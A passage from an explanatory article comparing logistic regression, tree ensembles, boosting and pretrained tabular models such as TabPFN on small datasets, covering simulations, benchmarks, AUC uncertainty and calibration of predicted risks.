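| 8,138 | 513 | 2.39 | 2.28 | 3.10 | 4.17 |
| 15,105 | 951 | 2.35 | 2.15 | 3.16 | 4.11 |

The error curves for logistic regression and boosting meet at about 266 deaths, or 27 per feature. By then, logistic regression's error had almost stopped falling, while boosting's was still falling. The median study in the review by Dhiman and colleagues had 100 events, which would put it well before that point. Flexible methods also tend to get less data per feature in practice. In a review cited by Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues, machine learning studies had a median of 3.4 events per feature, and regression studies had 8.

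The number of rows boosting needs to catch up with logistic regression depends on the true pattern. When the true risks came from a logistic regression, boosting needed at least four times the recommended number of rows to reach an error of two points. When they came from a boosted model, boosting had the right form, but the two methods still had nearly equal errors at 1,182 rows (2.37 and 2.38). Having the right form helped only with more data. At 15,105 rows, boosting's error was 1.01, compared with 1.79 for logistic regression.

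The forests did badly even with many rows, probably in part because of how they produced probabilities. Each tree predicted death or survival, and the predicted risk was the share of trees that predicted death. When deaths are rare, every tree may predict survival for a patient whose real risk is 10%. Most of the forests' predicted risks were exactly zero. Forests may do better if their trees stop splitting earlier and the forest averages the death rates in the trees' final groups.

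A second set of simulations used 54,081 patients with heart failure, of whom 11.3% died within 30 days. The relationships were curved, and the researchers also tested a logistic regression with splines. With 2,922 patients, about 330 deaths and true risks generated by a spline model, the spline regression had an error of 2.79 points, compared with 3.57 for boosting and 4.29 for straight-line logistic regression. The spline regression even had a lower error than a random forest on data generated by a random forest (9.51 versus 10.15). Much of boosting's advantage over ordinary logistic regression can therefore disappear once the regression includes curves, if there are enough events to estimate them.

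The simulations probably overstate the performance of the tree methods somewhat. The researchers chose each method's settings using ten simulated tables per scenario, but an analyst with a single small table has much less data for choosing them. Even the smallest sample had about 75 deaths, nearly four times as many as the invented table.

### Pretraining on artificial tables

Trees and boosting know nothing about a problem until they get its table. A tabular foundation model has already learned from other tables what relationships between features and outcomes tend to look like. The best-known of these models is TabPFN, which belongs to a class called prior-data fitted networks. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain the method for statisticians in *TabPFN*. Pretraining repeats five steps:

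1. A program draws a random data-generating process, a set of variables in which some influence others. It calculates each variable from its causes plus random noise, using functions that may bend, jump or interact.
2. The program simulates a table from this process, with some variables as the features and one as the outcome.
3. It hides the outcomes of some of the rows.
4. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, takes in the table and outputs a probability for each hidden outcome.
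5. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the log-likelihood of the hidden outcomes.

The next round uses a new process and a new table. The second version of TabPFN went through about 130 million tables.

After pretraining, the weights stay fixed. A doctor with the invented table gives the network all 200 patients and their outcomes, along with a new patient's features, and gets back a probability for the new patient. The 200 rows work like a prompt to a language model, and researchers call this in-context learning. The doctor has no settings to tune, which helps because tuning is unreliable on a small table.

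The network learns to approximate an average over all possible explanations of the table. In symbols,

P(death | x, D) = Σ P(death | x, h) × P(h | D)

where D is the table, x the new patient's features, and h one possible data-generating process. Zhang and colleagues write the sum as an integral, because there are infinitely many processes. The weight of each process depends on how well it fits the table and how common it was in pretraining:

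P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) × P(h)

The last term, P(h), is the prior, which lets the network learn from few rows. In the earlier example, two of the three diabetic patients over 80 from a care home died. Suppose explanation A has a prior probability of 95% and puts the risk of death for such patients at 15%. Explanation B has a prior probability of 5% and puts the risk at 50%, because the combination is especially dangerous.

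The probability of two deaths among three patients is 5.7% under A and 37.5% under B. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.055 and 0.019, so B now has a probability of 26%. The predicted risk for the next such patient is 0.74 × 15% + 0.26 × 50%, or 24%. A tree that put the three patients in their own group would predict 67%. With six deaths among nine such patients, B would have a probability of 94% and the predicted risk would be 48%. The prior has much less influence with nine patients than with three.

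The network learns to approximate this sum without calculating it. Suppose that pretraining included many simulated tables resembling the doctor's, and that the hidden patient died in 24% of them. Predicting 24% gives the best average log-likelihood on those tables, so training pushes the network towards that prediction. Older Bayesian methods approximate the average with a long computation for each new table. TabPFN needs a long computation only once, during pretraining, and then makes each prediction in a single pass through the network.

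*TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, describes the last step of this version's calculation as a weighted average of the known outcomes. For each new patient, the network gives every training patient a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights of the 20 patients who died add up to 0.24, the predicted risk of death is 24%. The network gives larger weights to training patients whose internal representations are similar to the new patient's.

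A fixed ridge penalty in logistic regression is also a kind of prior, but TabPFN's prior covers much more, including curves, interactions and irrelevant features.

The prior can also be wrong for the problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated tables with a continuous outcome and 100 features that all had the same true weight. TabPFN predicted much worse than ordinary linear regression. Adding rows reduces ordinary overfitting, but it did not help here. The researchers suspect that such tables were rare in pretraining, but they could not check because the pretraining tables are not public.

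### From TabPFN to TabPFN-3.5

The first TabPFN, released in 2022, handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 numerical features. Later versions raised the row limit a thousandfold and the feature limit sixtyfold.

| Version | Release | Rows | Features | Parameters, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
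| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200, or 2,000 with 100,000 rows | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Prior Labs' own documents give different size limits for TabPFN. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a model built for 50,000 rows, but *Introducing Scaling Mode for TabPFN* (2025) reports strong performance up to 100,000. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) puts the limit at a million rows and 6,000 features at the same time. The Prior Labs documentation recommends up to 6,000 features, sets a maximum of 20,000, and warns that the row and column maximums may not work together.

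For a table of 200 rows, these limits hardly matter, and changes to the network and the prior are more relevant. The original TabPFN turned each row into a single list of numbers. Version 2 represented every cell separately and compared cells both along rows and down columns, which improved predictions but required a lot of computing resources on large tables. It also added support for categories and missing values. TabPFN-3 returned to one representation per row, after first summarising the columns.

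TabPFN-3.5 encodes each value both as a rescaled number and as its rank within the column. The ranks stay the same if a skewed laboratory value is replaced by its logarithm. Prior Labs also changed the simulated tables to include more features, categorical features with many values, and test rows from a different group than the training rows. The standard model averages eight predictions, each from a reshuffled copy of the table. A version called TabPFN-3.5-Thinking uses more computation for each prediction, but its method is secret.

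The developers describe TabPFN's pretraining as synthetic, but some versions have also used real data. Prior Labs trained the default classifier of TabPFN-2.5 further on real tables. For version 2, the developers used real tables to decide which of several trained networks to release. This matters for benchmarks because a model may do better on tables used to select it. TabPFN-3 learned only from simulated tables.

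TabPFN has several recent rivals. TabICLv2 is an open model, and TabPFN-3 borrowed its two-stage design. In *tabicl pretraining the best tabular learner*, Varoquaux, who helped to develop the first TabICL, describes it as useful for up to 100,000 rows but notes that predictions can take a lot of computation, since the model has to process the training rows as well as the new case. TabPFN-3.5 can store the processed training rows to avoid repeating that work. Mitra-v2 also learns only from synthetic tables. Other rivals include Google's TabFM, EXAONE Tabular, TabDPT-Turbo and SAP-RPT-1.

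The licence for TabPFN-3.5's published weights allows free use for research and internal testing, but organisations such as hospitals and lenders need a commercial agreement to use the model or its outputs in business decisions.

### What pretrained models behave like

A model that can represent almost any relationship may still predict much like a simple one when it has few rows. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) tested this with the original TabPFN. One dataset had 57 tissue samples, 22,283 gene measurements and three classes: normal, biopsy and cancer. All methods ran on their default settings because there were too few samples for tuning. Over ten random splits of the data, TabPFN almost matched logistic regression and clearly beat a boosting method and a support vector classifier. It also stayed close to logistic regression when the test samples came from a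 laboratory batch missing from the training data.

The two methods can make different predictions even when their accuracy is close. McCarter also gave TabPFN a single feature with one training case of each class, at −1 and +1. Logistic regression would predict a probability that rises steadily from one side to the other. TabPFN's curve had a small wiggle between the two points and moved back towards uncertainty beyond them. Averaging over reshuffled copies of the data mostly removed the wiggle, but not the return to uncertainty. In another test, repeating the case at −1 made TabPFN more confident in the opposite class on the far side, which makes little sense.

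With two features and one training case per class, the averaged TabPFN behaved roughly like a nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new case the class of the most similar training case. Version 2 did worse in these toy settings and produced bumpy probability curves. Real datasets are far larger, but the tests show that a pretrained model can produce odd shapes that no analyst would choose.

Zhang and colleagues compared TabPFN version 2 with the lasso on simulated tables with 50 or 500 rows and 100 features, of which between one and 30 affected a continuous outcome. The true relationship was a weighted sum, as the lasso assumes. They also tuned the lasso's penalty on 1,000 additional rows, which an analyst with a small table would not have. TabPFN still tended to predict better when ten or fewer features mattered, and its lead grew with more rows and a stronger signal.

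The same experiments show why. To recover weights from TabPFN, the researchers fitted an ordinary linear regression to its predictions. With 500 rows, a moderate signal and five features that mattered, the lasso's estimates of those features' weights typically had a bias of about 0.13, for a true value of 1, because its penalty shrinks real effects too. TabPFN's estimates had a bias of about 0.02 and almost the same variance. When 30 features mattered, the lasso had both less bias and less variance. TabPFN therefore works best when a few features carry most of the signal. Researchers who build medical models often choose features that earlier studies found important, so the assumption that few features matter may suit those tables less well, though these experiments used far more features than most clinical models.

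For yes-or-no outcomes, Zhang and colleagues compared TabPFN with a simple method, linear discriminant analysis, which, like logistic regression, predicts from a weighted sum of the features. TabPFN made fewer errors on tables with five features, even when the assumptions of discriminant analysis were true. Above 2,000 training rows, it did about as well as the best possible classifier. These results come from simulations with simple, smooth patterns, which a broad prior is likely to include.

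In *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*, Ye, Liu and Chao (2025) trained a linear model on the network's internal representation of each row and found it about as accurate as TabPFN itself. The pretrained network therefore seems to represent the cases in a way that lets a weighted sum separate them, but the sum is no longer over features that a doctor would recognise.

TabPFN has been weak on tables with many features, at least in version 2. Ye and colleagues compared five methods on 18 datasets with at least 2,000 features. TabPFN v2 had an average rank of 3.4, where 1 is best, while logistic regression had 2.3. The developers recommended no more than 500 features for version 2, and the limits have risen since.

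Below such widths, irrelevant columns seem to do little harm. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) simulated tables with 1,500 training rows in which only two features affected the outcome, then added random columns to increase the total number of features from 4 to 512. TabPFN's AUC remained high throughout. The signal was strong, with an AUC of 0.97 at eight features, so the result may not hold for a weak signal and 20 deaths.

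### Language models given the table as text

General language models such as Claude can also learn from examples in a prompt. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested whether such models could replace a specialised tabular model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the training rows with their outcomes and the test rows without them, as plain text, and asked for a class for each test row. The model could not run code or use any other tools.

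Language models may have memorised well-known datasets from the internet, so the researchers first tested for this by removing every training row of one class and having the model classify rows of that class. A method that learns only from the rows it is given cannot predict a class it has no examples of, and all eight conventional methods scored zero. But the language model recovered the original labels of two datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers, almost perfectly. The researchers left out datasets like these and kept 11 of the original 19.

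On those 11, the model scored only 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 matches the best conventional method. Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested five possible reasons. Separating the classes more clearly helped the model much less than it helped the other methods. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference. The text format was not the problem either, since the model nearly always found and copied the answer when the researchers put it in one of up to 60 columns.

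The number of features did matter. The researchers replaced each table's columns with random mixtures of them, using from one mixture up to the original number of features. More mixtures preserve more of the original information, so a learning method should do at least as well with them. All eight conventional methods, including logistic regression, stayed level or improved. The language model got worse, losing about 0.009 on the scale for each added column. From about 16 columns, it did no better than guessing the most common class on most datasets. The same happened when the researchers spread simulated data with only two underlying dimensions over up to 64 columns.

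With two features, the language model behaved like a method that compares distances, and its predictions matched those of a nearest-neighbour classifier on 91% of test points. On the real tables, none of 252 conventional models matched more than 65% of its predictions, and the researchers do not know how it makes those predictions. In the two-feature tests, the model's description of its own rule did not match the data in 14 of 20 cases.

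The main experiments used one model from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which sells a competing tabular model. The random mixtures removed the columns' meaning, so the experiment could not show whether a language model benefits from knowing that a column contains age or blood pressure. That knowledge could matter most on very small tables. A language model that can run code can more simply fit a logistic regression or call a tabular foundation model instead of predicting from the text itself.

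## Which method ranks cases better on small datasets

In simulations by Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues, logistic regression predicted risks more accurately than boosting until the dataset had roughly 27 deaths per feature. The true risks are known in a simulation, but they come from a model that researchers chose. Researchers have also compared the methods on hundreds of real datasets, mostly by AUC or the percentage of correct classifications. In these comparisons, a small test set or careless testing can make one of two equally good methods look better.

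### Hand's argument

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand argued that much of the reported improvement in classification methods was not real. Simple methods capture the large patterns in a table, and each later refinement adds less. On ten datasets, Hand compared the error rate of linear discriminant analysis, a weighted-sum method like logistic regression, with the lowest he could find for any method. On a diabetes dataset, the error rate was 35% when always guessing the more common outcome, 22.1% with discriminant analysis and 19.8% with the best method. Discriminant analysis therefore achieved 85% of the best method's improvement on the 35% rate, the lowest share among the ten datasets.

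Hand also doubted the rest of the gain. The inventor of a new method often runs the comparison and knows how to get the most out of that method but not its rivals. A lead of a point or two may disappear if later cases differ from those in the test.

However, a method can achieve most of the possible improvement and still make many more errors than the best method. On one of the ten datasets, which describes regions of images, discriminant analysis achieved 91% of the possible improvement but misclassified 8.3% of cases, about six times the best method's 1.4%. Tables of patients and borrowers rarely allow error rates that low, so Hand's argument probably fits them better than it fits image data.

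In 2018, Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix ran a much larger test, comparing a random forest on its default settings with unpenalized logistic regression on 243 datasets. The forest had the higher accuracy on 69% of the datasets, and its average lead was 0.029 in accuracy and 0.041 in AUC. The lead tended to be larger on tables with many features for their number of rows, where unpenalized logistic regression overfits most. The researchers warned that the result depended noticeably on their rules for including datasets.

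### Medical comparisons

Medical researchers often fit a logistic regression and a few machine learning methods to the same patients and report the AUC of each. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 such studies from 2016 and 2017. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate features and eight events per feature. The reviewers counted penalised logistic regression as logistic regression, not machine learning.

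The reviewers checked whether each comparison used sound validation and gave both methods the same candidate features, the same kind of feature selection, the same treatment of continuous features and the same correction for rare events. They rated a comparison as having a low risk of bias only if it met all five criteria, so an unclear description of any one of them ruled out that rating.

They then compared the AUCs on a log-odds scale, ln(AUC/(1−AUC)), because the AUC cannot exceed 1. The last column of the table converts the result back to the AUC scale for a case where logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75.

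| Comparisons | Number | Average lead of machine learning, log-odds scale | Equivalent machine learning AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |

On average, machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression in the 145 sounder comparisons, though the interval includes a lead of about 0.03 for either. Single decision trees did worse than the other machine learning methods, which performed about equally. Most of the logistic regressions were basic. Only seven of the 71 studies clearly checked for curved effects, and 63 did not mention interactions.

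The review cannot establish that bias caused the whole lead in the other 137 comparisons, because the weaker studies may also have covered different problems, including some where flexible methods really help. Hu and colleagues object that the reviewers did not examine whether sample size, the number of features or tuning explained the differences in AUC. The studies also predate pretrained models.

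Later reviews have covered narrower fields. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* applied five very similar checks to 12 studies and rated nine at low risk of bias. In the other three, the machine learning model and the logistic regression used different features. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a 2025 review of models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from having a blocked artery reopened, found an average AUC of 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for machine learning models. The regression AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 and the machine learning AUCs from 0.65 to 0.98, a wide range that the reviewers attribute to small samples and overfitting. The models came from different groups of patients, so the averages don't show which method ranks cases better.

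### How testing can favour one method

Several common mistakes inflate the scores of flexible methods more than those of logistic regression. One is choosing a method's settings on the same rows that later test it. Suppose an analyst tries 50 settings of a boosting method, all with the same true AUC, and chance moves each measured AUC independently by about 0.02. The highest measured AUC will then be about 0.045 too high. The errors of similar settings are usually correlated, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but logistic regression without a penalty has no settings to choose and gains nothing from this mistake.

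Selecting features on the full table before cross-validation leaks information about the held-out cases, and it can produce an excellent score even when the features carry no information about the class. In *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 features of pure noise, and kept the 100 features most strongly correlated with the class. Cross-validation of a nearest-neighbour method on those 100 features gave an average error rate of 3%, when the true rate was 50%.

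Christodoulou and colleagues found that validation was unclearly reported or possibly biased in 48 of the 71 studies they reviewed. Usually, researchers had tuned settings or selected features on all the data, or had not described what they did. Seven studies did not validate their models at all.

Unequal effort can distort a comparison in either direction. In 20 of the 71 studies, the researchers cut some or all continuous features into categories before fitting the logistic regression. This discards information, whereas a forest chooses its own cut-offs. Flexible methods can be put at a disadvantage if researchers leave them on unsuitable default settings or give them too little data. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, reviewed 152 cancer models from 62 studies and found a reported tuning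 method for only 31. Models that combine many others, such as random forests and boosting, had a median of only 1.7 events per feature.

### How much of an AUC is chance

Even a fair test can pick the wrong method if it is small. Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 for the standard error of an AUC, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from its true value. For m deaths, n survivors and an AUC of A, it is

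SE = √{[A(1−A) + (m−1)(Q₁−A²) + (n−1)(Q₂−A²)] / (mn)}

where Q₁ = A/(2−A) is the estimated probability that two random deaths both rank above one random survivor, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1+A) is the probability that one random death ranks above two random survivors.

The invented pneumonia table has 20 deaths and 180 survivors. If the AUC is 0.80, then Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64. The three terms in the square brackets, 0.16, 0.51 and 12.73, add up to 13.40. Dividing by 20 × 180 = 3,600 gives 0.00372, and the square root of that, 0.061, is the standard error of the AUC.

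Almost all of that total comes from the last term, which depends on the number of deaths. If there were 1,800 survivors, the standard error would still be 0.060 with the same 20 deaths, but it would fall to 0.019 with 200 deaths.

A comparison needs the standard error of the difference between two AUCs. If two methods were tested on separate groups of 200 patients, it would be √2 × 0.061, or 0.086. Testing both on the same patients reduces it, because the methods share much of their luck. When a patient who looked healthy dies, both models will probably have ranked that patient low, so both AUCs fall and the difference hardly changes. If the two AUC estimates have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

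SE × √(2(1−r))

This is 0.039 with r = 0.8 and 0.027 with r = 0.9. DeLong's test, a standard method from 1988, estimates the correlation from the predictions.

Pairing helps a great deal, but the invented table is still too small. Even with a correlation of 0.9, a difference has to reach about 0.053 to be significant at the usual 5% level. For an observed lead of 0.02 to be significant, the table would need about 143 deaths among 1,430 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.02, it would need about twice as many. These figures treat the two models as fixed, so they don't account for the variation that cross-validation adds by training a new model in each round.

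Testing on many datasets can reveal a lead too small to detect on any single one. If two methods were equally good, the chance that a given one would win on at least 13 of 14 unrelated datasets is about 1 in 1,100. Such a result shows only which method tends to do better, so a doctor with one table of 200 patients still cannot tell whether that table is an exception.

### Tables with at most 500 rows

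Most benchmarks contain few very small tables. PMLBmini is an exception, with 44 tables that Knauer and colleagues drew from a large public collection. The smallest has 32 rows and the median is 204, according to a companion paper on the same data, *Squeezing Lemons with Hammers* (Knauer and Rodner, 2024).

The researchers compared ridge logistic regression with four more complex systems. AutoPrognosis and AutoGluon automatically try many methods and combine the best. The original TabPFN and HyperFast are pretrained networks, and HyperFast generates a small network for each new table. Every method had up to an hour per round of three-fold cross-validation.

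Logistic regression matched or beat the best of the four other methods on 16% of the datasets. It came within 1% of the best AUC on 34% of them, within 2% on 48% and within 3% on 55%.

Comparing one method with the best of four others makes it look worse than it is, because the best is chosen after seeing the test results. If all five methods were equally good, each would come first on about 20% of the datasets by chance, which is not far above 16%. The gaps are also not much larger than the noise. A 3% gap at an AUC of 0.80 is 0.024, while the standard error of a paired difference on a dataset with 100 events and 100 non-events would be about 0.020 if the two AUC estimates had a correlation of 0.8.

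But chance was probably not the whole explanation. Across the 44 datasets, AutoPrognosis and TabPFN ranked significantly higher than logistic regression, while AutoGluon and HyperFast did not. However, TabPFN's developers had used 45% of these datasets while designing the simulated tables for its pretraining, which probably inflated its score. When Knauer and colleagues removed the overlapping datasets, no difference between any of the methods remained significant. Only about 24 datasets were left, so this is weak evidence that the methods are equal.

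The number of rows barely predicted how far a complex method would lead logistic regression, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.08 for the four systems. For events per feature, the correlations were between −0.20 and −0.36, so the complex systems tended to lead by slightly more when there were fewer events per feature. Learning curves for conventional flexible methods suggest the opposite, but a learning curve follows one problem as its table grows, while these correlations compare 44 problems, some of which are harder or less linear than others.

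Knauer and Rodner also looked for other properties of the tables that might predict which method would do best. AutoPrognosis and AutoGluon seemed to do better where the classes were harder to separate, and the pretrained networks seemed to do better where the features had certain distributions. These patterns are only tentative, because the researchers tested 3,932 properties on 44 datasets, and about 200 would pass a 5% significance test by chance if none had any effect.

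They advised starting with logistic regression and moving to a more complex model only if logistic regression does not perform well enough. That advice is based on the first version of TabPFN, but the 2026 benchmarks include newer versions.

### Biomedical tables

*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets, ranging from patient records to measurements of thousands of genes. The largest tables have more than 200,000 rows, and 16 of the 94 tasks involve predicting numbers instead of classes. The researchers tuned most models with up to 100 settings and cross-validated on tables of up to 500 rows.

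The main ranking covers the 21 models that can handle every task. Some of their average ranks are below, where 1 would mean a model was best on every dataset.

| Model | Type | Average rank out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | pretrained | 8.0 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | pretrained | 8.2 |
| CatBoost | boosting | 9.1 |
| LightGBM | boosting | 10.0 |
| Ridge | linear with penalty | 11.2 |
| Lasso | linear with penalty | 11.4 |
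| Random forest | tree ensemble | 11.6 |
| Plain linear model | linear | 15.2 |

No method was consistently best, since even the leader had an average rank of 8. The ten best models, including TabICLv2 and both boosting methods in the table, did not differ significantly from each other. The penalised linear models ranked just below that group and slightly ahead of the random forest.

The plain linear model ranked four places behind ridge, a bigger gap than the three places between ridge and TabICLv2. A study that uses a linear model without a penalty as its baseline, as Couronné and colleagues did, can therefore attribute a gain to flexibility when a penalty would also have provided it. Part of the gap between the plain model and ridge may be due to tuning, because the plain model was one of the two models the researchers did not tune.

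Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues also split the 78 classification tasks into four groups at the median numbers of rows and features. A pretrained model scored highest in each group. TabICLv2 led on tables with few rows and few features, the group closest to the invented table, and a version of TabPFN-2.5 trained further on real data led on tables with few rows and many features. The gap between pretrained models and the classical methods, including the linear models, narrowed as the number of features per row increased. With thousands of genes and a hundred patients, there may be too little information for any method to find more than a simple pattern.

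Public datasets from 15 of the tasks overlap with sources used to pretrain some of the models. Some of the researchers also helped develop two of the competing models, HyperFast and iLTM, but neither ranked first overall.

### Credit data

The clearest test of current pretrained models against logistic regression comes from lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 classifiers at predicting loan defaults on 14 datasets. The datasets have 1,000 to 532,428 rows and default rates of 6.7% to 40%. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation and tuned the conventional methods with 20 trials per fold, but ran the pretrained models on default settings.

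Two further experiments tested the effect of scarce data. The first cut the nine datasets with at least 30,000 rows down in small steps to 100 rows. The second took six large datasets with default rates above 15% and deleted defaults until they made up only 0.25% of the remaining rows. The methods were not tuned in either experiment. The table gives the average AUCs.

| Method | Full size, 14 datasets | 750 rows, 9 datasets | 15% defaults, 6 datasets | 0.25% defaults, 6 datasets |
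|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.783 | 0.718 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | 0.693 | 0.778 | 0.715 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.683 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.716 | 0.689 |

On the full-size datasets, TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 and a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13, though its lead over CatBoost was small. Baesens and colleagues treated any difference below 0.01 as unimportant and estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than CatBoost and a 43% probability that the two are practically equivalent. They estimated an 87% probability that TabPFN-3 is better than logistic regression.

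Despite its pretraining, the original TabPFN had an average AUC of 0.703, below that of logistic regression. However, it can use only a small part of a large table.

Logistic regression might have done better with more feature preparation. The benchmark rescaled its numerical features but apparently added no terms for curved relationships. Lenders who build credit scorecards often divide income or age into bands first, which lets the model fit such relationships. It is unclear how much of the 0.049 gap to TabPFN-3 such preparation would close, but adding splines removed much of boosting's lead in the heart failure simulations described earlier.

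#### Few rows

At 750 rows, CatBoost, a conventional flexible learner, led logistic regression by only 0.004, compared with 0.035 at full size. The two figures come from different sets of datasets, and only the second involves tuning, but a smaller lead with fewer rows is expected from learning curves.

TabPFN-3 still led logistic regression by 0.027 and CatBoost by 0.023 at 750 rows. Its lead over CatBoost shrank to 0.009 at 30,000 rows, which is good evidence that pretraining helps most when data is limited.

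Cross-validation set aside a fifth of the 750 rows for testing, so each model learned from at most 600. The original datasets have an average default rate of about 20%, so those 600 rows would contain roughly 120 defaults, six times as many events as the invented table has. Below 750 rows the curves became noisy, and Baesens and colleagues do not draw conclusions from the smallest samples.

A small sample from a large dataset may also differ from a dataset that was small to begin with. For example, a bank with 100,000 loans may record them more uniformly than a new lender with 750. The benchmark includes two tables that were originally near this size range, with 1,000 and 1,225 rows. On the 1,225-row table, TabPFN-3's AUC was 4.4% higher than CatBoost's. Across the 14 datasets, its relative lead tended to shrink as the number of rows grew, but there were exceptions, and the largest lead was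 on a table of 100,000 rows.

#### Few defaults

When the default rate fell from 15% to 0.25%, logistic regression lost the least AUC. Its average dropped by 0.027, compared with 0.065 for TabPFN-3 and 0.087 for CatBoost. At the 0.25% rate, CatBoost had a lower AUC than logistic regression, but the two pretrained models were still ahead of it by about 0.03.

This fits the weakness of trees when events are few, but CatBoost scored only 0.006 below logistic regression. The smallest of the six datasets has 30,000 rows, and at a default rate of 0.25% it would keep about 59 defaults, or 12 in each test fold. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.006 in tests of that size, though averaging over six datasets makes this somewhat less likely. It is safer to conclude that boosting lost its lead than that logistic regression overtook it.

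These tables still contained tens of thousands of borrowers who repaid, so a model could also learn what ordinary borrowers look like. A table of 200 patients with 20 deaths has few cases of either outcome.

#### Overlap with pretraining data

Baesens and colleagues checked whether their datasets appeared in the published lists of real tables used to pretrain two of the models, TabDPT and Real-TabPFN (a version of TabPFN trained further on real data). They found three overlaps, and neither model did noticeably better on the shared datasets. TabDPT had an average rank of 13.0 on its two shared datasets and 12.5 on the other 12.

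TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 were trained only on simulated tables, so they cannot have memorised any of the 14 datasets. Their developers may still have used well-known public credit datasets to choose between versions, as happened with the first TabPFN, and the audit could not rule this out. Such exposure is very unlikely for the two private datasets, which include the table of 100,000 loans where TabPFN-3 had its largest relative lead over CatBoost, 5.9%.

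#### A good ranking with the wrong average

TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. TabICLv2 underestimated it on 13, and its average prediction across all 14 was 0.68 points too low. CatBoost overestimated the rate by 1.27 points on average, while logistic regression had an average error of only 0.08 points.

Logistic regression's average prediction almost automatically comes close to the average outcome in the test rows, because its intercept makes the two averages match in the training rows and both sets of rows came from the same dataset. This match does not show that its predictions for individual borrowers were right.

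The AUC does not measure this kind of error. The error does not affect a lender that uses TabPFN-3 only to decide which applicants are safest. But a lender that used the same predictions to plan for losses on 10,000 loans would expect, on average, 142 fewer defaults than would occur. Baesens and colleagues point out that banks usually estimate default rates in a separate calibration step after ranking borrowers, and that such a correction could also remove the bias in TabPFN-3.

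## Whether the predicted probabilities are right

Models with similar AUCs can give the same patient very different risks, because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compares five models fitted to the same six features of 6,087 patients with leg symptoms that suggested a blood clot. Their AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, but for one patient, logistic regression gave a risk of 36%, a neural network 37% and a random forest 3%.

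Differences in predicted probabilities can change treatment. Doctors often rule out a clot when the risk is below 2%. Logistic regression, ridge regression and the neural network all had an AUC of 0.84, but their results differed at this threshold. Logistic regression missed 2% of the clots and correctly ruled out a clot in 31% of the patients without one. The neural network missed 18% of the clots and correctly ruled out a clot in 75% of the patients without one. About 5% of the patients it placed below the threshold had a clot, so its lowest predicted risks were too low, although the researchers judged it well calibrated overall. Ridge regression gave every patient a risk above 2%, so it did not rule out a clot in anyone.

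### Measuring calibration without knowing the true risk

Medical records show whether a patient died, but not whether the risk beforehand was 10% or 20%. To check predictions, researchers have to group patients with similar predicted risks and compare those risks with the share who died, which is unreliable in small groups. Suppose a model correctly gives 200 patients a risk close to 10%, and a researcher divides them into ten groups of 20. By chance, the share who die in each group will differ from 10% by about five percentage points on average, so the expected calibration error would be about 0.05 even though the predicted risks are correct.

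Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. With less data, they consider it reasonable to report only the calibration intercept and slope.

A low calibration error also doesn't prove that a model is useful. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena* that giving everyone the average risk produces a roughly calibrated model that cannot tell patients apart. The Brier score avoids this problem by measuring both calibration and the ability to separate cases, but it cannot show which of the two caused a difference. *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning* compared models that predict brain haemorrhage after stroke treatment. On patients from outside the training data, the boosting method XGBoost had the best Brier score (0.047, compared with 0.051 for TabPFN and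 0.053 for logistic regression) but the lowest AUC (0.931, compared with 0.955 for TabPFN and 0.949 for logistic regression).

### A simulation with known risks

Ebrahim avoided these problems by inventing patients whose true risks he knew. He registered the plan in October 2026, before the main run, including the rules for deciding whether one method was better than another. Each patient had six continuous features and two yes-or-no features, and the true risks followed one of four patterns:

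- Linear: the log-odds were a weighted sum of the features, as logistic regression assumes.
- Curved: two of the features also had bent effects.
- Interacting: the effects of some features depended on the values of others.
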